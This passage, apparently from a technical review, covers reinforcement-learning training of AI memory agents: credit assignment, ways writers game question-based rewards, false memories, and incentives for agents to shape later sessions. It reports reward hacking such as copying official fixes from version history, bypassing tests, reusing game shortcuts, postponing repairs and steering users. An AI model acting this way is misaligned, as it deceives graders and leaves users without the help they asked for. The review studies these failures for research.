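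This reward covers the whole conversation, unlike Hy-Memory's windows, because the questions come after the last step. But an irrelevant entry that the search returned earns as much as the one containing the answer. If the answer is wrong, the trace assigns no blame, and a fact that the writer left out has no entry to trace.

Ma and colleagues found that tracing did not improve the score on its own. Averaged over two benchmarks, training on the final answers alone scored 0.627 and adding the trace gave 0.622, although the average memory shrank from 92,400 tokens to 60,700. Adding questions about each chunk instead of the trace gave 0.639, and adding both gave 0.663. One plausible explanation is that the trace has useful entries to pick out only once the chunk questions have taught the writer to record facts.

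### Taking a memory away to see what changes

A trace can show that the reader found an entry without showing that the reader needed it. To test whether the reader needed it, the trainer has to change the memory and check whether the answer changes.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HiMPO*, did this for agents that carry a summary through one long task, in the style of MEM1 and MemPO. After each rewrite, the trainer puts the old summary back, keeps everything else in the context the same, and asks how likely the model is to produce the correct answer with each version:

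$$\Delta_t = S(\text{new summary}) - S(\text{old summary}),$$

where $S$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. No new text needs generating, because the trainer only scores an answer it already has.

HiMPO is designed to avoid penalising a summary for errors it didn't introduce. Suppose a search returns a false date and the agent copies it accurately into its summary. The final answer is wrong, so plain GRPO penalises the summary along with the rest. Under HiMPO, the false search result is in the context with either summary, so copying it changes little and $\Delta_t$ stays near zero. If the search instead returns the right date and the agent leaves out an important fact when recording it, $\Delta_t$ is negative.

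The trainer compares $\Delta_t$ across rollouts at the same step, then scales it by how likely the model would have been to write that summary if it had been given the answer. When the two measures disagree, the credit shrinks. The trainer also passes part of each step's credit back to earlier steps, halving it with each step back, because an early note may become useful only once later searches build on it.

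When Yan, Shen and colleagues planted false search results, faithful summaries received 42% as much credit or blame as under MemPO, or 58% after adjusting for how the two methods score undisturbed summaries. When they blanked out one summary, the largest change in credit fell on the right step 68% of the time, compared with 41% for MemPO. Performance improved less, with average F1 on combined Wikipedia questions rising from 37.6 to 40.2. In a separate ablation, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 49.8% of questions exactly when trained with the full method, 47.3% with only the comparison of old and new summaries, and 43.1% without any memory reward.

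They also checked whether the credit matched what happened when the agent carried on without a rewrite. On 250 tasks with four questions each, they put the previous summary back at a chosen step and let the agent continue. Undoing the rewrite with the most credit lowered F1 by 0.030, a random one by 0.011 and the one with the least credit by 0.003. These effects are in the expected order, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the rank correlation between credit and effect was only 0.16. MemPO's scores did worse, with a correlation of −0.08. How much a summary helps predict the answer now is apparently a poor guide to how much it will help after several more searches.

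Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, applied the idea to a memory bank that lasts across sessions. Their writer, an 8-billion-parameter model, goes through one session of about 22 turns in eight rollouts from the same bank. At the end, a frozen reader takes a quiz using each rollout's bank and lists the entries it relied on. The software then deletes a listed entry, searches again and has the reader answer again. A write earns credit according to what happened to its entry:

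| What happened | Credit |
|---|---|
| The search never returned the entry for a correct answer | 0 |
| The search returned it and the answer was correct | 0.3 |
| The reader also listed it as evidence | 0.6 |
| Deleting it made the correct answer wrong | 1.0 |
| Deleting it made a wrong answer correct | −1.0 |

Ordinary questions work poorly for this test because people repeat themselves. When Jia and colleagues removed the turn containing the evidence for a real LoCoMo question, the reader answered incorrectly only about 5% of the time. They estimate that measuring such a small effect would take about 340 repetitions per question. They therefore generated questions and kept only those that the reader could answer from one particular turn, but not from the rest of the conversation or from general knowledge. Removing that turn made the answer wrong 98.7% of the time. This selection favours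 facts that come up only once, such as an allergy mentioned in passing.

Deleting an entry from the memory bank had less effect than deleting the original turn, changing the answer in 68% of cases. In most of the others, another entry held the same fact. In a separate check on 154 deletions, the reader had listed every entry that proved necessary, but about a third of the entries it listed were unnecessary. A trainer that relied on the list alone would give those entries too much reward.

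The deletion tests improved training considerably. On LoCoMo, the writer scored 63.4% when trained only on quiz results, 70.2% with credit for retrieved and listed entries, and 77.5% with the deletion tests as well. LongMemEval scores followed the same pattern, at 66.0%, 72.5% and 79.0%. The first step also added a small model that predicts how useful each operation will be, but the second added only the deletion tests. When Jia and colleagues gave the same number of top scores to listed entries chosen at random, the writer reached only 70.5% on LoCoMo. The benefit therefore came from rewarding the right entries, not from a more generous reward. This is the best evidence among these systems that accurate credit matters.

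Better credit assignment surprisingly added 14 points here but only three F1 points in Memory-R2. The two papers use different measures, and their memory banks also differ. Jia and colleagues' software keeps every turn of the conversation word for word, alongside whatever the writer stores, and the writer can't delete anything. The reader can therefore often answer correctly whatever the writer did. In nearly half of their rollout groups, every rollout got the same quiz score, which left plain GRPO nothing to learn from in those groups. Memory-R2 doesn't keep this word-for-word record, so its rollouts' scores probably differed more often.

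Because of the same design, the writer learned to organise facts so that a search finds them, but got little practice at deciding what to keep. The reward also extends only to the end of the session. The trainer then picks one of the eight banks at random to start the next session. This avoids Hy-Memory's bias towards the best bank but, as in Hy-Memory, leaves earlier writes out of later updates.

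About three quarters of the entries never appeared in any search result during training, and deleting all of them changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Jia and colleagues conclude that these entries contributed nothing. That is correct for the questions they asked, but some of the entries could be useful for other questions. For example, a note about penicillin might never be retrieved until somebody asked about antibiotics.

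### What only a rerun can show

Tracing shows that a fact was in the memory bank, that the search returned it and, if the reader lists its sources, that the reader cited it. Fei and colleagues call their attribution "evidence-based rather than counterfactual", because recovering a fact does not prove that a particular write caused the answer.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves that a log may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or harmed. The argument also applies to memory. An agent might write a note on half its tasks, choosing which half based on something the log doesn't record, and succeed on all of them. The same log could result whether notes help or harm on average. If the tasks with a note would have failed without one, and the others would have succeeded either way, writing a note raises the success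 rate by 50 percentage points on average. If the tasks with a note would have succeeded anyway, and a note would have made the others fail, writing one lowers it by 50 points.

To isolate a write's effect, the trainer can restore the situation just before the write, try the alternatives, and let everything afterwards proceed under the same rules. Zhang shows that the average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of that effect. Memory-R2's local reruns provide such an estimate for effects that appear by the end of the session, but they can't measure later effects because the trainer stops them there.

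Deleting an entry from a finished bank only approximates the effect of never writing it, because later writes can depend on what the bank already holds. Suppose the agent notes the penicillin allergy on Monday, and the user mentions it again on Wednesday. The agent sees that the bank already has the fact and writes nothing. If the trainer deletes Monday's note on Friday, the agent gets the answer about antibiotics wrong, and the note looks essential. But if the agent had skipped the note on Monday, it would probably have written one on Wednesday and answered correctly on Friday.

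To measure how much this matters, Jia and colleagues replaced each of 300 writes and merges with no operation and replayed the rest of the conversation. Their credit scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the replayed effects. The correlation was higher for new entries (0.78) than for merges into existing ones (0.61). The largest group of errors, about 12%, were early writes that got too much credit because later merges would have made up for their absence. Another 7% got too little because later merges had built on them. Using the replayed effects instead would have reversed whether training encouraged or discouraged 8.7% of the operations.

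They used the replays only as a check, since each one requires rerunning the rest of the conversation to test a single write. Even a full replay measures a write only against the questions that follow. If nobody asks about medicine in the remaining sessions, the penicillin note appears to make no difference.

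## How an agent can score well without keeping useful memory

In most of these systems, the reward is a score on a set of questions, and the agent that writes the memory can raise that score without building a memory bank that would help in later sessions.

### Few reports of it happening

There are few published accounts of agents gaming a memory reward during training. Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly mention shortcuts only to justify a penalty or a rule. The exceptions are minor. Mem-α's writer copied some of its texts almost word for word, and one of Luo and colleagues' agents saved an unfilled checkpoint template, which the software accepted as a note.

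*Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that found existing solutions to software tasks in their environment. On one task, an agent used the project's version history to display the official fix, then made the same change. Others copied finished code from a build folder or a parallel source directory. The researchers deleted these copies and the history that revealed fixes, and protected the test files from tampering.

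A command that displays the official fix is easy to spot in a log, but a writer that has learned to drop whatever the questions never cover looks much like one with poor judgement. The lack of reported shortcuts in memory training is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

The closest result involving memory comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which evaluated models without training them. The models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried over between games and a planted way to find the solution. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all used this shortcut, often only after several games, and a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Two other models never used it. The result suggests that memory can preserve a shortcut as well as a useful fact.

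### Storing everything

If the reward counts only correct answers, a writer has little reason to leave anything out. Suppose a conversation has 20,000 tokens. One writer copies all of it, and the reader gets 80% of the questions right. Another keeps 5,000 well-chosen tokens but drops a few facts that turn out to matter, and the reader gets 74% right.

*Memory-R2* subtracts a penalty from the reward when the bank exceeds a budget, which is a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the conversation so far:

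$$\text{Comp} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{tokens in the bank}}{\text{tokens in the sessions so far}} - \alpha\right)$$

The table uses a budget of 30%, chosen for illustration, and a penalty weight of 0.3.

| | Bank size | Reward without penalty | Comp | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 20,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Selects | 5,000 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |

In a GRPO group split evenly between copiers and selective writers, the selective writer's advantage is −1 without the penalty and +1 with it. A penalty weight of 0.1 would barely be enough, with the copier scoring 0.73 and the selective writer 0.74. At 0.3, the copier scores higher only if it answers at least 21 more questions per hundred correctly. Shrinking a memory bank that is already within budget adds no reward, so this penalty gives the writer no reason to discard more than it has to.

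The researchers tried penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. A weight of 0.3 gave the best answers at both sizes, as measured by F1 and BLEU-1, which both score word overlap. A moderate penalty therefore seems to improve answers as well as save space, perhaps because searching a smaller bank returns less irrelevant text. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a small compactness reward. Its writer averaged 66.3 on held-out data with the reward and 61.8 without.

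A weak length penalty may leave most copying in place. In Mem-α, Wang and colleagues found that a brevity weight of 0.05 cut the memory bank for book summaries from 4,500 tokens to 2,200 but hardly changed its size on other datasets, including those with texts that the writer nearly copied.

*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the score by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty, so a writer whose memory bank yields no correct answers gains nothing by being brief. For most types of memory, it compares the amount written with the amount an expert model stored, and penalises writing far too little as well as far too much. The drawback is that the target is based on how much the expert stored, whether or not that amount suits the conversation.

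Hy-Memory charges for growth at each chunk. Let $g$ be the number of tokens added to the bank divided by the number of tokens in the chunk. Fei and colleagues set a lower threshold $\ell$, below which growth is free, and an upper threshold $u$, above which the full penalty applies:

$$x = \text{clip}\left(\frac{g-\ell}{u-\ell},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad \text{pen} = \frac{e^{3x}-1}{e^3-1}.$$

The penalty is only 0.18 halfway between the thresholds, so a slightly wordy writer is penalized much less than one that copies text. The penalty is based on tokens rather than entries because the writer could otherwise grow the bank by making each entry longer.

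The full penalty has a weight of 0.3, while the agent can receive up to 1 for a chunk's own probes and up to 2 for questions that span chunks. Copying a chunk therefore still increases the total reward if it raises the probe score by more than 0.3 or the multi-chunk grade by more than 0.15.

A size penalty is also the same for a penicillin allergy as for a compliment of equal length. Fei and colleagues therefore added *traps*, which are questions about text that the writer should not have stored, such as generic encouragement from the assistant. The correct answer is that the bank contains no such record. If the writer stored the compliment, even in shortened form, the search is likely to find it and the reader gives the wrong answer.

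In a chunk with three ordinary probes and one trap, failing the trap lowers the probe score by 0.25, nearly as much as the full growth penalty. But about 85% of chunks in the training data have no trap (there are 8,599 traps for 57,616 chunks, with at most one per chunk), and in the coding data 97% have none. An empty memory bank also passes every trap, so traps work only alongside questions that reward keeping information. Fei and colleagues did not test the system without the traps or the growth penalty, so nobody knows how much either one helped.

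### Keeping only what the questions cover

A third writer could beat both writers in the table by storing 1,000 tokens that cover exactly the facts the questions test. It would score 0.80 with or without the penalty. The writer can't see the questions in advance, but over thousands of them it can learn which kinds of facts they usually test.

The defence against copying makes this worse because it penalises a memory bank that exceeds its budget. Storing a fact that no question ever concerns can't improve the answers, so once the bank is over budget, the fact's only effect on the reward is a slightly larger penalty. In the toy case, the reward also included a small penalty for writing but never counted the benefit.

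This is only a prediction, because nobody has shown that a writer was good at remembering a type of fact before training and dropped such facts afterwards.

One remedy is to ask about more facts. Fei and colleagues based their probes on a list of ways that writing to memory can go wrong. Some probes check whether a main topic has crowded out a smaller detail, and others check whether the writer kept personal information that the user mentioned casually. Either type could cover an allergy mentioned among shopping lists. But to reduce judging costs, they kept only about 173,000 of the roughly 410,000 probes that passed their checks. The writer might earn no reward for keeping a fact that only a discarded probe covered.

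Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-Mem*, argue that more questions will never be enough, because the reward still depends on which ones somebody generated. They keep a question score and add a reward that needs no question, based on *conditional mutual information*:

$$r = I(\text{session};\ \text{new entry} \mid \text{existing memory}).$$

This measures how much information the entry adds about the session beyond what the bank already contains. A second note that Andrew adopted Buddy would score close to zero. The software estimates this by turning the session, the entry and related memories into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It removes the part of the session and entry embeddings that existing memories explain, then measures how closely the remainders point in the same direction.

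An exact copy of the session would get the highest possible value, 1, so this measure could bring back the copying problem. To limit this, a further step gives the most reward to moderate values, and separate penalties discourage length and duplication. Using a single list of numbers to represent the whole session creates a weakness that is harder to fix. If the session is mostly about groceries, a passing remark about penicillin barely changes that list, so a note about groceries could score higher than one about penicillin. Wang and colleagues report that the combined reward transfers better to new kinds of memory task than a reward based on questions alone, and that the question-free part works less well by itself.

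*SUMONE* (2026) removes the questions, so the agent can't prepare for particular ones. The agent summarises its old history, the software masks parts of that history, and a frozen model tries to reconstruct them from the summary and the remaining context. A closer reconstruction earns a higher reward, minus a penalty for length. However, unless the masking favours important passages, recovering a weather request counts as much as recovering an allergy.

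Some rewards do the opposite and favor memories that contain the answer's wording. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) trains an agent that reads a long text with a known question in mind. After each memory update, the agent receives a reward equal to the increase in *recall*, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in its memory. This term doesn't penalize extra words. If the answer is a city, a memory that lists twenty cities gets full recall as long as the right one is among them. The agent must still give the right answer at the end, which limits the damage, but the memory reward would encourage the kind of clutter that made MemAgent lose Tata's headquarters.

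### Long answers and lenient judges

A reward can also depend too much on how the answering model phrases its answers. Yan and colleagues trained Memory-R1's Answer Agent with PPO, once using exact match as the reward and once using a language-model judge's verdict.

| Reward used in training | F1 | BLEU-1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 41.05 | 32.91 | 57.54 |
| Judge's verdict | 33.69 | 23.36 | 63.58 |

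Each agent did better on the kind of score it was trained on. When asked whether John and James studied together, the agent trained on exact match answers "Yes". The agent trained on a judge's scores gives a 22-word sentence that also mentions their online programming group and the memories it relied on. Both answers are correct, but the longer one gets a lower F1 score.

Giving longer answers is one of the few shortcuts that have been measured, though it concerns the reader and may not be much of a shortcut, since some of the six-point gain in the judge score could come from better answers. But longer answers are less risky when the judge doesn't penalize length. The judge prompt in *Memory-R2*, which follows earlier work including Memory-R1, tells the judge to be generous and accept an answer that "touches on the same topic/date" as the reference. An answer that includes more is more likely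 to meet that standard.

Yan and colleagues chose exact match, mainly to make comparison with other systems easier, but that choice has its own problems. In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that SimpleMem beat A-Mem on LoCoMo when scored by F1 (0.268 to 0.116), but a judge scored A-Mem higher (0.480 to 0.294). F1 measures word overlap, so it can reward an answer that repeats the reference but adds "not".

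Fei and colleagues tried to make the judge stricter. For each question, the judge receives a list of points that earn credit and a list of tempting wrong answers, including facts that used to be true. Before training, they checked that it gave full marks to the reference answer and a paraphrase, part marks to an incomplete answer, and nothing to a wrong answer or a refusal. Paraphrases scored 0.90 on average in a pilot. They have not yet measured how often the judge agrees with people.

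### When the reader covers for the writer

A capable reader can answer correctly from a poor memory bank. *Memory-R2* checked how many of the dialogue turns needed as evidence were missing from the bank. In a version with separate models for extracting facts and managing the bank, 33% were missing, but the judge still marked 78.9% of answers correct. Another version divided the sessions into four chunks. It was missing only 14.5% but scored lower, at 73.9%.

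If each question needed exactly one turn, the reader in the first version must have answered at least 12% of the questions correctly without the evidence. It could have found the same fact in another turn, guessed, or benefited from the generous judge. The reader's prompt also allows it to use general knowledge when the memories are insufficient.

Counting evidence also has limits, because the software checks only which turns the entries cite. An entry that cites the right turn but garbles its content still counts as present, so a writer rewarded on this measure could learn to attach correct citations to useless text.

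Training the reader and writer together makes the problem worse, because better reading can raise the reward even if the memory bank does not improve. Most systems therefore freeze the reader while they train the writer. The writer may then learn to suit that one reader, for example by using abbreviations that another model would misunderstand.

*Memory-R2* shows little sign of this. Training the writer raised F1 by 19.1 points with GPT-OSS-120B, the reader used in training, and by almost as much with the untrained 7-billion-parameter reader. This suggests that the writer didn't depend on one reader, but the test used the same kind of questions, so it doesn't show that the writer kept facts for other purposes.

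### False memories behind correct answers

Suppose a memory writer correctly records that Andrew has two dogs, but adds that he is a vet, which he never said. If the later questions are only about the dogs, the writer gets the same reward as for an accurate entry. The invented job stays in the memory bank and could distort the answer if someone later asks for career advice.

Yang and colleagues, at Samsung and the University of Notre Dame, collected errors of this kind from other trained agents. MEM1 read that none of a church's mosaics had survived, but stored a description of them as lively. MemAgent was given labelled examples of spoken commands and recorded that the user had added a new email address on a particular date. Mem-T added a railway president to an entry about a genus of cactus. These examples show that correct answers on a benchmark don't guarantee an accurate memory bank.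 The agents were working in a setting different from the one they had trained in, so they may simply have made mistakes, rather than invented facts because training rewarded it.

TRUSTMEM checks each update directly. A frozen language model, the verifier, receives the new text, the edits and the entries they affect. It gives a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the update keeps the important new information, preserves valid old entries, and adds only what the evidence supports. The reward is

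$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{act}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{ver}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{eff}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{type}}.$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the score on later questions, $R_{\text{act}}$ measures whether the edits run, $R_{\text{ver}}$ is the verifier's score, $R_{\text{eff}}$ rewards a compact bank, and $R_{\text{type}}$ measures whether entries are specific and not empty. The verifier's score has a weight of only 0.1, so it can't outweigh many wrong answers. The trainer therefore also uses the verifier's scores to pick the best and worst of eight updates to the same chunk. If those two scores differ by more than 0.15, it trains the model to prefer the better update.

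The comparisons seem to matter more than the reward. On held-out data, the average score was 58.7 without the verifier's reward, 60.3 with its score used only as a reward, and 66.3 with the comparisons as well, so checking for false memories didn't reduce correct answers.

Yang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o-mini to look for serious errors in each update:

| | TRUSTMEM | Best other system (calculated) | Reduction |
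|---|---|---|---|
| Important fact omitted | 8.08% | 13.5% | 40.1% |
| Fact distorted | 0.14% | 0.67% | 79.1% |
| Fact invented | 0.01% | 0.02% | 50.0% |

The 50% reduction in invented facts would mean one invention instead of two in 10,000 updates. The improvement is substantial for omissions, which are by far the most common error. The judge looked for much the same faults that the verifier had trained the writer to avoid, which probably helped TRUSTMEM. The judge and verifier are both language models, so they might miss an unsupported detail that sounds plausible. One of the paper's examples of a good entry places an air base "near Edinburgh, South Australia", which the quoted input doesn't mention.

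HaluMem, a benchmark for false memories, is a more independent test because TRUSTMEM was not trained on it. Mem-T answered 59.4% of its questions correctly and gave false answers to 26.1%. TRUSTMEM answered 55.2% correctly and gave false answers to 6.1%. A reward that counted only correct answers would favour Mem-T, although most people would probably prefer TRUSTMEM. However, TRUSTMEM's correct, false and missing answers add up to only 74%, while those of every other system add up to about 100%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so TRUSTMEM's true rate of false answers could be higher.

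### Keeping the answer out of reach

Memory training needs reference answers, and the writer or reader could score well without any memory if those answers leaked into the wrong place. Fei and colleagues control what each model receives:

| | Receives | Never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The conversation and the relevant part of the bank | Questions and reference answers |
| Reader | The question and the memories found by the search | Reference answers and marking rules |
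| Judge | The question, the reader's answer, the reference and the marking rules | The memories found by the search |

The judge cannot see the memories, so the bank gets credit only if the reader can use it. If the judge could see them, it might give credit because the right fact was somewhere in the bank, even though an outdated entry had led the reader to the wrong answer.

The software also keeps the judge's lists of required facts out of the bank and the search query. Fei and colleagues have not yet checked whether the training data contains near-copies of their test conversations, which would be another kind of leak.

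They also count each rollout only once per chunk in the group average that GRPO uses as its baseline. Some memory systems call the model several times for one chunk, and if every call counted separately, a writer could shift the baseline by making more calls.

### Rewards for a bank that disappeared

Software bugs can also let an agent score well without useful memory, even if the agent is not exploiting a shortcut. Fei and colleagues list several that they found only by checking parts of the system that seemed to be working. In one, the memory bank did not carry over from one window to the next, but the files were still on disk and the rewards were still above zero.

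Their reward design may explain this, because most questions concern facts from the current window, which a writer can store in time even if it starts with an empty memory bank. It would do badly only on questions that also need older facts, and it could still earn partial credit on those for the recent facts.

The software also treated badly formatted output as a technical failure and removed those attempts from training. A valid but poor write could then be penalized while a broken one was not, which could have taught the writer to produce broken output. Fei and colleagues now keep the badly formatted attempts and give them a low reward. This problem matters most for small models. When Jiang and colleagues ran a memory system called Nemori on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 30% of its memory operations had formatting errors, compared with 18% on GPT-4o-mini. They warn that such an agent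 can keep talking fluently while failed writes corrupt its memory.

In another case, a command that was supposed to read the whole bank returned only the first page of results, so the number of entries seemed to stop growing. A size penalty based on that count would also have stopped growing, so the agent could have stored more without any added penalty. Elsewhere, failed writes left empty banks that the system marked as complete. Mixed-up identifiers also attached requests to the wrong rollout, which would give one writer credit for another's work.

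Fei and colleagues check that the memory bank persists by reopening a saved one before training and looking up a record that should be there. This confirms that the storage works, but not that the reward depends on it. Trainers could test whether it does by emptying the bank between windows and measuring how far the reward falls. If the reward barely changes, the agent can earn nearly all of it without remembering anything from earlier windows.

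## What an agent gains by shaping its later sessions

The memory writers in the previous section could change only the memory bank. An agent that acts for a user in session 1 can also change what session 2 is like. It can leave work undone, influence what the user asks for next, or leave instructions for itself. Once the reward for session 2 counts towards actions in session 1, training encourages any of these actions that raise the total reward, whether or not the user benefits.

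### Four ways to make a later session pay

The table compares the useful note from the toy case with four other actions an agent might take in session 1. The numbers are invented, and each shows how much the action changes the reward.

| Action in session 1 | Session 1 | Later sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a useful note | −0.05 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Postpone a repair | −0.60 | +1.00 | +0.40 |
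| Steer the user towards easier requests | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Leave an instruction to use a shortcut | −0.05 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Look for a flaw in the grader and record it | −0.20 | +0.15 each | −0.05 with one later session, +0.10 with two |

All five actions cost something now and pay later. Training works from the totals, so it can't tell the useful note from the rest.

Suppose a user's backups have stopped working. Repairing them on Monday earns only 0.6, because the user asked for several other things too. If the agent leaves them broken, the user asks again on Tuesday, when the repair is the whole task and earns 1. The agent gains 0.4 by waiting, and the user goes a day without backups. This can happen only if later tasks depend on what the agent left undone, which isn't the case in the Shop episodes described earlier, where the purchases come in a fixed order and a wrong one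 ends the episode. A discount would help in this example, since with *g* at 0.5, postponing the repair loses 0.1 while the useful note still gains 0.1. With other numbers, there might be no discount that discourages postponing the repair and still rewards the note.

An agent that completes 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones will succeed 65% of the time if the user asks for both equally often. If it says in session 1 that hard requests rarely turn out well, and 80% of later requests are then easy, it succeeds 80% of the time. The remark is difficult to penalise because it might be honest advice. An agent can steer requests this way only if the user, real or simulated, chooses the next request partly based on what the agent said. The multi-session systems described earlier use requests that researchers wrote in advance, so the problem would first appear in an assistant trained on conversations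 with returning users.

Suppose a grader checks only part of the work, so the agent can pass by taking a shortcut. Doing the job properly passes 70% of the time. The shortcut passes 90% of the time but gives the user what they wanted only 20% of the time. The agent takes the shortcut in one session out of ten without a note, and in eight out of ten with a note recommending it. The note raises the pass rate from 72% to 86%, but the share of sessions that give the user what they wanted falls from 65% to 30%. This can happen wherever the agent acts on its own stored text or code and the grader can pass bad work. CAMG-RL keeps the agent's files between purchases, and SAGE keeps its functions and gives extra reward when one of them helps complete the next task. If the same shortcut worked everywhere, training would build it into the weights and the agent wouldn't need a note. Notes matter for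 shortcuts that work for only one user or project, which is also where notes that help the agent do the job properly are most useful.

In the table, the effort of searching for a flaw in the grader lowers reward by 0.2. The search succeeds half the time, and knowing the flaw raises later success from 70% to 100%. Searching lowers expected total reward when one later session counts, but raises it when two count, and with five the net gain is 0.55. Rewarding success over more later sessions can therefore create an incentive to search that wouldn't exist with fewer. The incentive also requires that the agent can learn something about the grader and that the same grader scores the later sessions. Coding environments are the most exposed, because the tests often run in the agent's own workspace.

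A writer scored on fixed questions, as in Memory-R1 or Hy-Memory, can't shape later sessions in most of these ways. The conversation has already taken place, so nothing the writer stores can change what the user says or which questions are asked. The writer can still influence the reader, for example by storing an instruction to answer at length, which might get a higher reward from a lenient judge.

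### When a learner starts to influence its own future

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The incentive to change users is *present* if doing so would improve the recommender's score. It is *revealed* if a learner with plenty of capacity and training would learn to do it, and *hidden* if not. In these terms, rewarding session 1 for success in session 2 deliberately reveals an incentive that single-session training tends to hide.

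They tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and reduces the reward on the next move by 1, so a learner that trains only on its immediate reward should defect. Cooperating, like writing a useful note, gives up some reward now for more later, but here it represents unwanted influence over the future.

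Simple learners defected, and Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated, even though each learner's updates still used only the immediate reward. Selection operated over a longer period and favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

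Like selection, Q-learning could lead an agent to cooperate. This method estimates the value of each action from experience, and an agent using it came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its cooperation tended to follow cooperation, and it overestimated the value of cooperating. This happened only from a starting point that the researchers had set up; otherwise the agent always learned to defect.

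Rewarding an agent only for the current session may therefore not be enough to prevent it from influencing later ones. A company could train an assistant on single sessions and then keep whichever version brings the most users back, which would select for influence on later sessions. But choosing among a few versions is much weaker selection than in the experiments, which used populations of up to 1,000 and repeated rounds of copying.

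To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This method, which they call *context swapping*, reduced cooperation nearly to the level of simple learners, except in some small populations, where cooperation reached 20%.

Fei and colleagues and Jia and colleagues use shared starting memory banks in their systems, which has a similar effect. A write that makes the next stretch of conversation easier helps every rollout equally, so it receives no advantage.

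In a simulated news service, showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift. Because the researchers had built the drift into the simulation, the result shows that selection can strengthen such an effect but is weak evidence about real users.

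### Shortcuts that agents reuse from memory

Language-model agents pick up shortcuts from stored experience without being trained to. Some agents save interactions that earned good feedback and retrieve similar ones to guide new decisions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases for such agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, a medical agent had records of success with reassurance and deep breathing, and it gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had scored well in the past but harmed the user or the business in the new situation in more than 60% of cases.

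The researchers wrote those memories by hand, so the result shows how agents use a misleading record but is little evidence of what they would record themselves. In another test, a coding agent summarised strategies from its own work over three rounds. Afterwards it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The agents in *The Memory Trap* were also misled by notes they had written themselves. Neither case involved a reward for later success. The models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reused a shortcut from game to game, but the software kept their full history, so they didn't need to write the shortcut down.

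In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied how a shortcut spreads between agents. They used reinforcement learning to produce small coding models that bypassed the tests instead of solving the problem, then showed the passing programs to models that had not had this training. After seeing ten programs written for other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the tests in 84.9% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5 got feedback and could try again, it used a bypass in 24.9% of the tasks it had first failed. The shortcut also spread through a shared memory of past submissions and their results.

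One of their experiments closely resembles a single agent reading its own old work. In a chain of coders built on the same model, the first coder saw programs from the trained source, and each later coder saw only passing programs from the coder before it. On hard tasks, the bypass persisted in several chains after the source was gone. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro coders it became more common, and the code comments justifying it became more persuasive.

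They also worked out when a rare bypass will spread. If each coder reads $k$ stored programs, the share of bypasses is multiplied at each step by roughly

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0},$$

where $\theta_1$ is the chance of adopting the bypass after seeing it in exactly one of the $k$ programs, and $u_0$ is the chance of passing the tests when none of them contains it. Suppose an agent reads five programs and $\theta_1$ is 0.1. If it passes 40% of tasks without the bypass, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.25 and the bypass spreads. If it passes 80%, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.63 and the bypass dies out, because honest solutions crowd it out of the memory. Saving only work that passed is no protection, since a bypass passes too.

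When coders checked their own work, every model tested used fewer bypasses, though most still used some. Separate reviewers blocked most bypasses but also rejected some genuine solutions.

These experiments show that a recorded shortcut can persist and spread. None of them trained an agent on reward from later sessions, so they don't show whether such a reward leads agents to record shortcuts.

### Training each step without later reward

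*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes training agents on later reward, though within single tasks. It covers *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Leaving a note about a shortcut and then using it fits this definition.

Their method, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step $i$ on $r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$, the reward from that step to the end. MONA trains it on

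$$r_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer approved of at the time.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in three settings. In each, the methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later reward counted towards earlier steps.

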